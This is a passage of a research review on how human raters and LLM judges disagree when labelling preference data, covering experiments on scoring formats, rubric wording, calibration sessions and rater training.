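Some language models have a similar weakness when they act as judges. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but they could read their earlier explanations in the conversation. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply gave its choice without an explanation, the share of these false statements it accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected almost every time without their explanations.

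### One answer at a time or two side by side

Raters' judgments can also depend on the form of the question. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 for single answers, along with side-by-side comparisons of the same answers. The two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons.

That figure includes pairs in which both answers received the same score, such as 7, and one then won the side-by-side comparison. The researchers counted these as conflicts, although a person can give two answers the same score and still prefer one. Many scores were near the top of the scale, so this probably happened often. The side-by-side judgments were also noisy. A fourth rater matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one of the two verdicts was a tie.

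Some of the conflict seems to come from people applying different standards when they score answers and when they compare them. Bansal and colleagues examined examples and found that raters gave higher scores to answers packed with information but favored accuracy in comparisons. An error may be easier to notice when another answer contradicts it, so the same person could switch from rewarding detail to rewarding accuracy even when the instructions about quality don't change.

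Whether people score answers or compare them can affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to select answers from a language model. When people compared the results side by side, selection based on comparisons improved on the original model by 11.2 points, and selection based on scores improved on it by 5.3. When people scored answers one at a time, the improvements were 4 points for comparisons and 5 for scores. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may therefore overestimate the improvement.

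Scoring and comparing each have an advantage. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 experts score and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they came from scores (0.697). But a comparison can't show whether both paintings are good or both are bad, so the researchers set the scale using scores on which the experts agreed. Judging paintings by established criteria may differ from judging AI answers.

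A forced choice can also produce a winner when the rater has hardly any preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, and the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. When the models compared the answers directly, they still picked winners, but often picked a different one when asked again. In NVIDIA's data, by contrast, raters comparing answers with equal scores often agreed on which was better.

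### Could working conditions shift judgments?

Raters' judgments may also depend on how they feel at work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that prolonged stress or distressing material could change which answers raters reward, but they have no data of their own. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less is known about those who compare ordinary answers.

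The effects of strain would tend to average out if it shifted raters' judgments in different directions, but not if many raters worked under the same conditions and shifted the same way. Suppose rested raters prefer a careful answer to a quickly reassuring one 60% of the time, and strained raters 40% of the time. If strained raters supply three-quarters of the labels, the careful answer is preferred in 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 45% of comparisons. The reward model would learn to favor reassurance, and collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't correct this.

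Measuring agreement wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the strained raters would agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for signs in finished models, such as how early and how strongly the models offer emotional validation. But models could learn that style from many other sources. A more direct test would be to give the same raters the same pairs at the start and end of a shift and check whether their choices changed in the same direction.

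## Experiments with clearer instructions and rubrics

Developers can't see what raters assume, but they can reword a question, split it in two, or replace a broad criterion with a rubric. These changes may lead raters to agree with one another more often, bring their ratings closer to the standard the developer intended, or reveal an unstated assumption so that people can debate it. Each result can occur without the others, and most experiments measure only one or two.

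### Rewriting "appropriately cautious"

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and the rubric includes the line "The answer is appropriately cautious." One answer explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure drugs. The other just tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Of ten raters, five pick the explanation because they think caution means explaining the danger, and five pick the referral because they think it means leaving medical decisions to professionals.

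The developer could replace the line with either of two yes-or-no tests:

| Rubric line | Pick the explanation | Pick the referral | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is appropriately cautious" | 5 | 5 | 44% |
| "The answer tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist" | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| "The answer names a specific risk of combining the drugs" | 10 | 0 | 100% |

Raters agree perfectly under either test, but they choose opposite winners. If the developer wanted users to learn about the risk but wrote the test about pharmacists, agreement more than doubles while the share of raters who match the intended standard falls from half to none.

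To write either test, the author has to decide whether caution means explaining the risk or referring the user to someone, and so becomes aware of that assumption. Raters may not, because they see only the finished line and have no reason to suspect that there was a choice. Other assumptions remain in the new wording. An author who writes the line about pharmacists assumes that the user can reach one and that a referral is useful without a reason. Raters must also decide whether "you may want to check with someone" counts as a referral. An author who requires both the risk and the referral avoids choosing between them, but decides that every user should get the longer answer.

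In a prescriptive task, raters are supposed to apply a single view, so the developer may want the person who writes the instructions or rubric to make a decision instead of leaving it to ten raters. The developer still needs to check that person's view against something other than the raters' agreement.

### Asking the same people in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effects of the item, the annotator and the form of the question. They took 720 prompts, each with two answers, from Anthropic's 2022 data. Thirty-three graduate students scored the "quality" of each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better of the two answers and marked how much better it was. Two students judged each item. The instructions left "quality" undefined to allow personal interpretations.

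Agreement was similar in both formats. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices that included strength of preference. When the researchers converted the scores into simple choices, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 when students chose directly. This is evidence against the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable labels than scores.

However, the students disagreed about different items in the two formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if two students' labels were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in each format was only 0.25, where 1 means that the same items were ambiguous in both. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format, and that the difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

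This conclusion may be too strong. With two students per item, one careless label can make an item ambiguous in one format and clear in the other. An overlap of 0.25 is also above the 0.1 to 0.15 that two unrelated sets of this size would produce. No student repeated a format, so the study didn't measure their ordinary inconsistency. They made the same choice in both formats 60% of the time. In the three-day repeat test, ten people used the same format twice and favored the same answer 68% of the time. The two studies used different people and counted ties differently, but ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the apparent effect of format.

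Dsouza and Kovatchev also had small language models label the items, based on how predictable the two answers were to each model. Pairs of models agreed closely, with kappas of at least 0.75, but the items they disagreed on were rarely the ones that divided the students (an overlap below 0.07). The models also agreed with the students less than the students agreed with one another. A developer who looked only at agreement within each group would have preferred the models.

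### Splitting helpfulness from safety

A rater who has to give one overall preference must decide how much danger to accept in a useful answer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, removed that decision by asking separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other is complete and well organized. A rater can call the second answer more helpful and the first safer.

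The researchers collected labels both ways, using answers from their first round of training:

| What raters judged | Raw agreement | Kappa, if chance agreement is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness alone | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safety alone | 66.53% | 0.33 |

Raters also came closer to the intended standard when they made separate judgments. The researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

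The researchers had chosen and instructed their raters carefully, though. Candidates had to match the researchers' answer keys at least 90% of the time, and only 70 of about 200 passed. The researchers could also reject any batch with less than 90% agreement, which partly explains the high approval rate. Early discussions with the annotation team showed that raters might find the distinction between helpfulness and safety artificial and hard to grasp, so the researchers wrote two guides to explain it. Splitting the question without such guides might produce a smaller gain.

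Someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and in this project the engineers did so during training. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with harm scores above zero meaning unsafe. They then trained the assistant on this problem:

maximize the average helpfulness score, subject to: average harm score ≤ limit

A multiplier, λ, controls how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. It rises when the average harm score exceeds a limit and falls when the score is below it. The engineers set the limit at 0 for the first round of training and −3 for the next two. Because the limit applies to an average, very safe answers can offset an unsafe one.

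Raters who gave an overall preference had been making this trade-off without stating it, and probably not all in the same way. After the split, the trade-off was set by a number that anyone who reads the training settings can question. That number could still be wrong, and the raters no longer helped decide it.

### Asking about features or about rules

Many rubrics replace a judgment with factual questions whose answers determine the verdict. OpenAI did something similar when it replaced its question about potential harm with narrower ones. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people reach the same verdict by answering factual questions as they do by judging directly.

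The researchers used photographs and online comments rather than AI answers. They invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal code, a pet code for apartment buildings and a code for online comments. Each banned three features. The meal code, for example, banned high sugar content. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code. Twenty people who hadn't seen the code said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three. Another 20 people read the code and said whether each photograph or comment broke it.

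People found fewer violations when they judged whether the rule was broken. The gap averaged under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments.

Part of the gap may arise because errors on individual features add up. If a person wrongly reports each of three features 5% of the time, an item with none of them will still count as a violation 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Balagopalan and colleagues found that people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But they selected features to explain a verdict they had just given, so those who had found no violation had little reason to select any.

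Missing context could be another explanation, since "high skin exposure" may mean something different at an office than at a party. So the researchers told a third group what the features were for, such as judging whether meals were "healthy and wholesome". This group's judgments still differed significantly from those of people who judged the rule. For meals and pets, the added context made no significant difference.

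Some people may accept that a meal contains a lot of sugar and still think the problem is too small to count as breaking a rule. If so, their leniency is an unstated assumption, and a checklist removes it without anyone deciding to. A model that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on the answers about features found more violations than people did. That may be an improvement for a developer who wants strict enforcement, but it's an error if the developer wants the model to judge as people would. High agreement on the individual features would hide that error.

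### Physicians who share written criteria

Experts often disagree even when they have specific criteria. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers from AI models, physicians judged whether each answer met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. A model that graded the same answers agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

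Physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of the 29,511 cases, which is above the quoted range. HealthBench's own measure probably gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", although physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Two physicians who answered at random in those proportions would agree on about 65% of cases. The physicians' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Some criteria were much harder to meet than others, but few caused much more disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement.

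The remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts is at the level of individual cases. The researchers treat it as noise in professional judgment, but their model has no term for the quality of each answer, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality. The rate of disagreement gives a better estimate of the noise. Two physicians who judge the same case disagree about 22% of the time. Half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance from disagreement within cases, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation, which is still a large share for experts reading the same criteria.

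Missing information was one identifiable cause of disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked which prompts lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing, and which raised questions that medicine can't settle. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, so if physicians disagreed on 20% of clear prompts, they would disagree on 39% of unclear ones. Medical uncertainty had no effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). Physicians may agree well enough about what to do when the evidence is uncertain, but imagine different patients when a prompt leaves out the person's age or history. If so, adding those details to the prompt would reduce disagreement more than rewriting the criterion would.

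Even this cause explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the wording and length of the criteria together explained 1.2%. Physicians disagreed slightly more about evaluative criteria, which would include "appropriately cautious", than about factual ones. The true effect of wording may be somewhat larger, because three language models sorted the criteria into types and their classifications matched only moderately.

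### Rubrics from human and AI authors

HealthBench shows how far experts agree when they share criteria, but not what would have happened with other criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the rubric and kept the answers the same in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, favoring pairs in which the worse answer looked better because it was longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. Human experts then wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each prompt.

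Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs, once with the experts' rubrics and once with rubrics from Google's Gemini. The researchers counted a judgment as correct if it matched the preference already recorded in the dataset:

| Who judged | With human-written rubrics | With Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

The 31-point gap is large for a sample of 100, even with just two annotators. It shows that people who carefully follow a poor rubric will often reach the wrong verdict. It doesn't show that a good rubric is better than none, because the annotators never judged the pairs without one. The researchers did make that comparison for AI judges, on the full set. One version of Gemini scored 56.4% without a rubric, 58.0% with rubrics it had written itself and 85.3% with the experts' rubrics.

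One prompt in the collection reads, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a result. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so the answer that assumes 3% wins. The human-written rubric requires an answer to point out the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating from guessed figures, so the answer that asks for the rate wins.

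The human rubric reveals the assumption that a good assistant doesn't guess, which a preference label would have hidden. But many users would disagree with that assumption. An answer that said "At 3% a year you'd have about 291,000; what rate are you getting?" would fail the rubric because it includes a calculation. Anthropic's 2022 instructions, by contrast, favored adding a rough estimate in the flight-price example. Two groups of raters, each using one of these documents, could have perfect agreement within each group and still reward opposite behavior.

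The experts' procedure for writing rubrics also hid some of their differences. Two annotators independently drafted a rubric for each prompt, and a senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping the criteria that both supported and dropping anything subjective or ambiguous. If one annotator wanted the response to give an estimate and the other wanted it to ask a question, the final rubric might not show that disagreement. Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. Knowing how many of one annotator's criteria the other had also written down would show how much of the gap is a failure of the models and how much is ordinary variation between annotators.

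### Which edits to a rubric help

Most recent experiments on rubric wording use LLM judges, because a developer can run thousands of judgments on each version of a rubric. These experiments show how wording affects how closely an LLM judge matches human labels, but people might respond differently to the same edits.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared several edits to scoring rubrics. The study used existing human scores for student essays and for AI answers to detailed instructions, and gave the edited rubrics only to the AI judges. Adding context and three examples (a high, a medium and a low score), and asking about each criterion separately, usually made the AI judges agree more with the human scores. For word choice in one set of essays, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the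 human scores rose from 0.439 to 0.554. The examples helped less with Llama, the other judge, and sometimes made its scores worse.

Breaking an overall judgment into parts didn't reliably help. On the AI answers, GPT-4o's correlation with people's judgments was 0.536 when it gave one overall score. The correlation was 0.464 when it instead answered a list of yes-or-no questions one at a time, and 0.167 when it answered them all together and tended to answer "yes" to everything.

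Human experts had scored the same answers both ways, and their overall scores correlated with their own yes-or-no answers at only about 0.54. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the results may be weak because adding up the yes-or-no answers counts every question equally. A person who gives an overall score may care far more about one requirement than another. Weighting the questions would keep that information, but someone has to choose the weights, much as Safe RLHF required someone to choose a limit on harm.

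### Clearer rubrics that bring judges no closer to people

When judges disagree about a line in a rubric, a developer may conclude that the line is unclear and have a model rewrite it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this in October 2026. Han and Kim broke the rubrics of three existing datasets into 75 smaller criteria and had five AI judges from three companies apply them to a sample of items. A model then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. It saw the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human labels. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other criteria.

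The table shows how agreement changed compared with the original rubrics. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets.

| Material | Agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations from HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Conversations about set topics | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the gain of 0.069 met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance for a real effect. Rewriting the other criteria produced almost none of that gain, so the judges' disagreements showed where they read the rubric differently. But the judges moved no closer to the experts who had rated the summaries. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or a small loss is possible.

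Han and Kim explain that a model rewriting an ambiguous line without seeing human labels has no way to determine which reading the human raters had in mind. It may pick a different one and state it clearly, as in the ibuprofen example. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear lines, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what the lines should mean.

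The lack of an effect on the medical conversations is less informative. The model rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the items. The rewriting model and three of the five judges were all Claude models, so the new wording may have suited those judges particularly well.

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used human labels to rewrite guidelines. A model wrote up to 16 chains of reasoning about each item, and the researchers kept one that ended in the same score a person had given. They then had a model turn the reasoning they kept into step-by-step instructions and a more detailed scale. Across eight rating tasks, the average correlation between four AI judges and people rose from 0.316 to 0.361. Agreement among the judges rose from 0.580 to 0.621.

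In one of these tasks, the judges rated how engaging short stories were. The new guidelines raised their correlation with people from 0.303 to 0.380 but lowered their agreement with one another from 0.883 to 0.810. The researchers suggest that the old guidelines had let the judges share a bias. The correlation with people in that task varied too much for the gain to be statistically significant, but the result fits Han and Kim's, where agreement among judges was a poor guide to their agreement with people.

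The surviving arguments aren't records of what the human raters thought, because a model can reach a person's score for a different reason. Participants in the choice blindness experiment could similarly justify an answer they had rejected. For several of the datasets, the researchers removed items on which human raters differed widely, so the new guidelines describe judgments that people mostly shared and don't establish how a rubric should handle the items that were removed.

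### Criteria that change during grading

All these methods depend on someone knowing the intended standard before grading begins. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that even people who write criteria for their own use may not know it in advance. In the tool they built, EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria for a task, and the user edits them, then marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen uses these marks to choose automatic checks that match the user's judgment.

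In one study, nine professionals who worked with language models needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some graded outputs before writing down any criteria, but still refined their criteria as they continued and went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them in advance.

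An unexpected output can make graders notice an assumption they didn't know they had, which Gadamer calls being "pulled up short." Someone who writes "the answer should be concise" may realize, on reading a one-word reply, that they also expected an explanation. Of the experiments in this section, this one shows hidden assumptions coming to light most directly, but it observed only nine people, who were free to rewrite their criteria. Paid raters who make the same discovery usually have to work within a rubric that someone else wrote and they can't change.

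*RubricBench* followed the opposite rule and had experts write their criteria without seeing any answers. This stopped them from designing a rubric around an answer they already liked, but it also meant they couldn't discover overlooked requirements by reading the answers. A developer could get some of both benefits by letting rubric writers revise a rubric using one set of answers and then testing it on another.

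If a grader's criterion drifts halfway through a batch, the earlier and later labels measure different things, but a reward model will treat them as the same. The professionals in Shankar and colleagues' study could correct their earlier grades, but a vendor that has already delivered a week's labels may not have that chance.

A revised criterion may be a constructed preference, shaped by the outputs the grader has just read, rather than a closer description of what the grader wanted all along. A developer could test this by having the same grader grade new outputs a week later, without the revised rubric, and checking whether the revised criterion still predicts the grades.

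## Whether calibration sessions and guided reflection reveal assumptions

The professionals who tested EvalGen revised their criteria when an output surprised them. Paid raters usually work alone, but in a calibration session they may also be surprised by a colleague who judged the same answer differently. These sessions usually aim to make raters agree. Raters may agree because they have explained their assumptions to one another or because they have all adopted the trainer's, and their labels will look the same either way.

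### A calibration session, step by step

Suppose four raters judge the two answers about Paris. Two choose the single word and two choose the longer answer.

| Step | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ratings | Each rater chooses without seeing the others' choices | Each rater's own judgment, but not the reason for it |
| Comparison | The raters learn that they split 2–2 | That they differ |
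| Discussion | One says the user asked only for a name, and another says a student would want the background | The reading behind each choice |
| Ruling | The trainer tells raters to prefer the short answer unless the user asks for detail | The trainer's reading, if the trainer explains it |
| New ratings | All four choose short answers to similar prompts | Whether raters can apply the ruling |

The discussion is the step most likely to expose an assumption, because raters hear interpretations other than their own. But if all four raters share an assumption, it causes no disagreement, so nobody has a reason to bring it up.

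The ruling and the new ratings remove most of the evidence of an assumption. Labels that would have split 2–2 now come out 4–0, as if all four raters had wanted short answers from the start. If the trainer announces the ruling before anyone speaks, the group can reach 4–0 without anyone stating an assumption.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure in which a program first picks out items on which raters' uncertainty comes mainly from disagreement. Group members judge each item alone, see one another's judgments and explain their criteria. They then write a guideline for similar cases, whereas most groups would settle only the current case. The guideline leaves a written record of the discussion, but because it has to resolve the difference, it may omit the interpretation the group rejected.

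### Frame-of-reference training

For decades, organizations have trained people to rate employees and job candidates. The most popular method, frame-of-reference training, dates from 1981 and is meant to give all raters the same idea of good and bad performance.

*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-minute session for groups of three to ten. The trainer reads out definitions of five qualities, such as leadership and decisiveness, and discusses what a manager might do at each level of the scale. The group then watches a video of a manager who does well on some qualities and badly on others. Everyone rates the manager, and the group discusses the ratings on a whiteboard. Finally, the trainer gives a target score for each quality and explains why it is right.

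Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) combined the results of earlier studies to compare four kinds of training, including frame-of-reference training and rater error training, which warns raters about common mistakes such as leniency. Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated the analysis in *Rater training revisited* (2012) with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. *The effects of frame-of-reference and rater error training* (1990) cites earlier research which found that warning raters about mistakes gives them new biased habits. For instance, a rater warned about leniency might lower every score, including the deserved high ones.

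"Accuracy" in this research usually means closeness to scores set by experts. In the studies that Gorman and colleagues analyzed, the experts were three graduate students with an average of three years' experience. They rated each video separately, then met to agree on final scores. They gave one manager 2.7 out of 5 for leadership. A trainee who thinks good leaders mostly listen might give 3.5, which counts as an error of 0.8. If the trainee gives 2.7 after training, the error disappears, but the score no longer reflects a view of leadership that other experts might have defended. Gorman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have long questioned such "true scores", partly because experts don't always agree.

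They also cite studies in which trained raters' ideas of good performance became less idiosyncratic and closer to an expert's. This is fairly direct evidence that a session can replace the assumptions behind a rating. Replacing them suits the role Coyne calls extension, in which raters stand in for the designers. The studies don't show that trainees noticed what they had assumed before.

Agreement and accuracy can also depend on different parts of the training. In the experiment in *Rater training*, practice improved raters' accuracy, and feedback on their practice ratings improved it further. Teaching raters the standards increased agreement but did not improve accuracy further.

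Frame-of-reference training doesn't work everywhere. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of surgical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive this training or none. The surgeons then rated trainees' stitching and knot tying. Training had no significant effect on the reliability or validity of the ratings, though a study of 47 surgeons could miss a modest effect. Surgeons may already share firm ideas about what makes a good knot, whereas most of the 471 students in the studies that Gorman and colleagues analyzed had never rated anyone's performance before. New crowdworkers may therefore gain more from such training than experienced annotators.

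### Essay markers who fit the scale to an impression

Testing agencies train essay raters in much the same way. Weigle (1994) found that training made raters more consistent because they came to share an understanding of the scale's terms and levels. Lumley, who summarizes that finding in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* (2002), wanted to know what raters do with the scale after training.

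Lumley chose four experienced raters with a record of consistent marking. They thought aloud while scoring 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, and 89% of their comments while scoring concerned features that the scale mentions. Judging by these figures alone, the training seems to have worked.

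Problems arose when a text didn't fit the scale. One task asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, but two candidates argued why they should win it. Rater 1 considered both texts irrelevant and gave each 1 out of 5 for task fulfilment, despite finding one of them "completely comprehensible". Rater 2 also objected to both but gave them 2 and 3. Rater 3 didn't object to their relevance but worried about clarity. Rater 4 objected only to the second text.

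The raters' training had covered this issue, and the guidance in their notes was to accept any text that had something to do with the topic. Rater 2 read that note aloud, decided that the text didn't have enough to do with the topic, compared it with the previous candidate's text and settled on a score. Much as Garfinkel would have predicted, the rater now had to interpret "something to do with" instead of "relevant".

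Lumley concludes that raters form a complex impression on first reading and then use the scale's wording to express and justify a score. The impression can include qualities the scale omits. One rater found a short text quite appropriate but thought it had too few ideas to earn a 4, although the scale doesn't mention the quantity of ideas. Such expectations may come from outside the training. *The Construction of Scoring Criteria for ESL Compositions* (2001) describes research in which raters compared essays with an ideal of good writing that they had formed mainly through their own reading.

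These difficulties are probably rarer in ordinary marking, since Lumley chose texts that had received surprising scores. Lumley still considers training necessary for consistent results. But the study shows that experienced raters can agree fairly well, use the vocabulary of the scale and still rely on different assumptions. It exposed those assumptions by using awkward texts and recording each rater's thoughts before anyone had settled the case. A trainer who uses only clear examples gives raters little chance to discover that they read a criterion differently.

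### Discussion among crowdworkers

Research on job appraisal and essay marking doesn't isolate the effect of the discussion itself. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested that effect in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* with 316 Mechanical Turk workers. Some judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a question with a written definition and usually a right answer.

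The procedure had four stages:

1. Workers labelled ten texts alone, highlighted their evidence and predicted whether others would disagree, and why.
2. The researchers formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Each member had to explain their choice in a text chat.
3. After another round of comments, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". They also selected the sources of the disagreement from a list.
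4. Workers saw the others' final choices and explained why the group had or hadn't agreed.

The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group ended with the same label. The "irresolvable" option meant nobody had to pretend to be convinced. However, workers had a reason to agree, because the researchers offered a 50-cent bonus for each case in which the whole group chose the correct answer.

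Some workers said the discussion had exposed assumptions. One wrote, "Others pointed out things that some of us had assumed in the sentence". The instructions told workers not to infer anything the sentence left out, but some had evidently done so without noticing until a colleague objected.

Discussion also made answers more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers. Workers who only reconsidered their labels did not improve significantly, and neither did workers who saw that others disagreed but couldn't discuss it. These two groups had only 24 and 26 members, so a small benefit might have gone undetected. Still, the group that discussed did significantly better than both. Comparing labels in a calibration session therefore seems to achieve little unless raters also explain their reasoning.

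Groups were less likely to resolve a case when their members blamed a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. The researchers fitted a logistic model, in which the coefficient for a fuzzy definition was −1.45. If a group would have a 60% chance of agreeing when nobody blames the definition, the same group would have only a 26% chance when everyone does:

odds = (0.60 / 0.40) × exp(−1.45) ≈ 0.35, and 0.35 / 1.35 ≈ 0.26

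Workers named the source of their disagreement after the discussion, so their answers don't prove that fuzzy definitions prevent agreement. Someone who has just failed to persuade two colleagues may blame the definition. The answers are still useful, because the developer can rewrite a definition that a group blames. If the group blames personal taste instead, more discussion may only pressure the minority into giving in.

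Schaekermann and colleagues also report that groups split two to one adopted the original majority's label about half the time, and take this as evidence that members weren't just following the majority. This evidence is weak because the other half includes both unresolved cases and cases in which the dissenter won. To detect pressure from the majority, the researchers would need to compare how often each side persuaded the other.

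Groups whose members contributed similar numbers of words were also less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. Perhaps in less balanced groups, one member had noticed a detail and did most of the explaining, which is useful when a question has a right answer. But if the group were judging which answer about Paris is more helpful, the same imbalance could mean that everyone had adopted the most talkative rater's assumption.

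### Trained experts and outside annotators

If training changes how people read a criterion, trained and untrained annotators should judge AI answers differently. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two such groups on 209 prompts, each with two answers from a Chinese language model. One group was made up of experts, highly educated people inside the company who had been through several rounds of annotation training, and the other of outside annotators from the general public. Each group judged whether the first answer was better than, worse than or equal in quality to the second.

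The groups gave the same judgment on 70% of the items and opposite judgments on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether a difference between the answers was large enough to matter, which resembles the different thresholds that Yeh and colleagues found among their relabellers.

This comparison can't show what effect the training had, because the experts also had more education. They may have noticed errors that the outsiders missed, learned the company's preferences during training, or picked up those preferences by working there. Yan and colleagues also don't report how often members of the same group agreed. If two groups of outsiders would match on only 70% of items, ordinary disagreement among annotators would be enough to explain the gap between experts and outsiders.

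A developer could separate the two causes with four groups:

| | No annotation training | Annotation training |
|---|---|---|
| General education | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| High level of education | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Yan and colleagues compared something close to groups 1 and 4. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of training on people with a general education, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would show it for the highly educated. In a study of job assessment, Wirz, Melchers and colleagues (2013) treated assessors' training and background as separate factors, along with team size, and found that training had the strongest effect on accuracy. That makes training a plausible explanation for part of the gap on AI answers, but rating a job candidate's presentation is a different task.

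The researchers also had GPT-4 judge 85 of the items, and it matched the experts on 64% of them and the outsiders on 44%. The 64% isn't comparable with the 70% agreement between people, because the researchers chose the 85 items mainly from those on which the two human groups disagreed. They still treated the difference as if it showed that AI annotators are less consistent with experts. GPT-4's closer match to the experts on these items could mean that both were more often right or that they shared an educated taste in answers.

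### Asking raters which parts of their identity mattered

All the training described so far aims at agreement. Other researchers have tried to bring out raters' assumptions without settling who is right. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) call their method reflexive annotating. Thirty crowdworkers judged the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for a beauty product, which the researchers had filled with cues about gender and fairness.

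Participants first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of each text, read it again and highlighted the passages that had influenced them. They linked each passage to one or more parts of their identity, such as age, class or native language, and explained the connection. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five participants later gave interviews.

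Some people noticed something on the second reading that they had missed on the first. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. Her explanation now contradicted her rating, so a developer who kept only the ratings would train on a judgment she no longer fully held.

Other assumptions stayed hidden on the form, even though the task was designed to bring them out. Another participant highlighted a passage about welcoming women's input but didn't write that she approved of it. It took an interview for her to explain that her approval had seemed obvious.

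The tags on the form could also mislead. One participant argued that an advertisement for luxury products would exclude people on low incomes, but tagged the passage only with her gender. Anyone who analyzed the tags without the text would conclude that she had been thinking mainly as a woman. A few participants wrote almost nothing, in one case just "Women". The researchers interpret this as withdrawal from a demanding and personal task, not as misunderstanding, though it's impossible to tell which from a single word. In the interviews, one participant described childhood memories of assimilation as a little emotional to revisit, and another felt awkward and guilty about her advantages.

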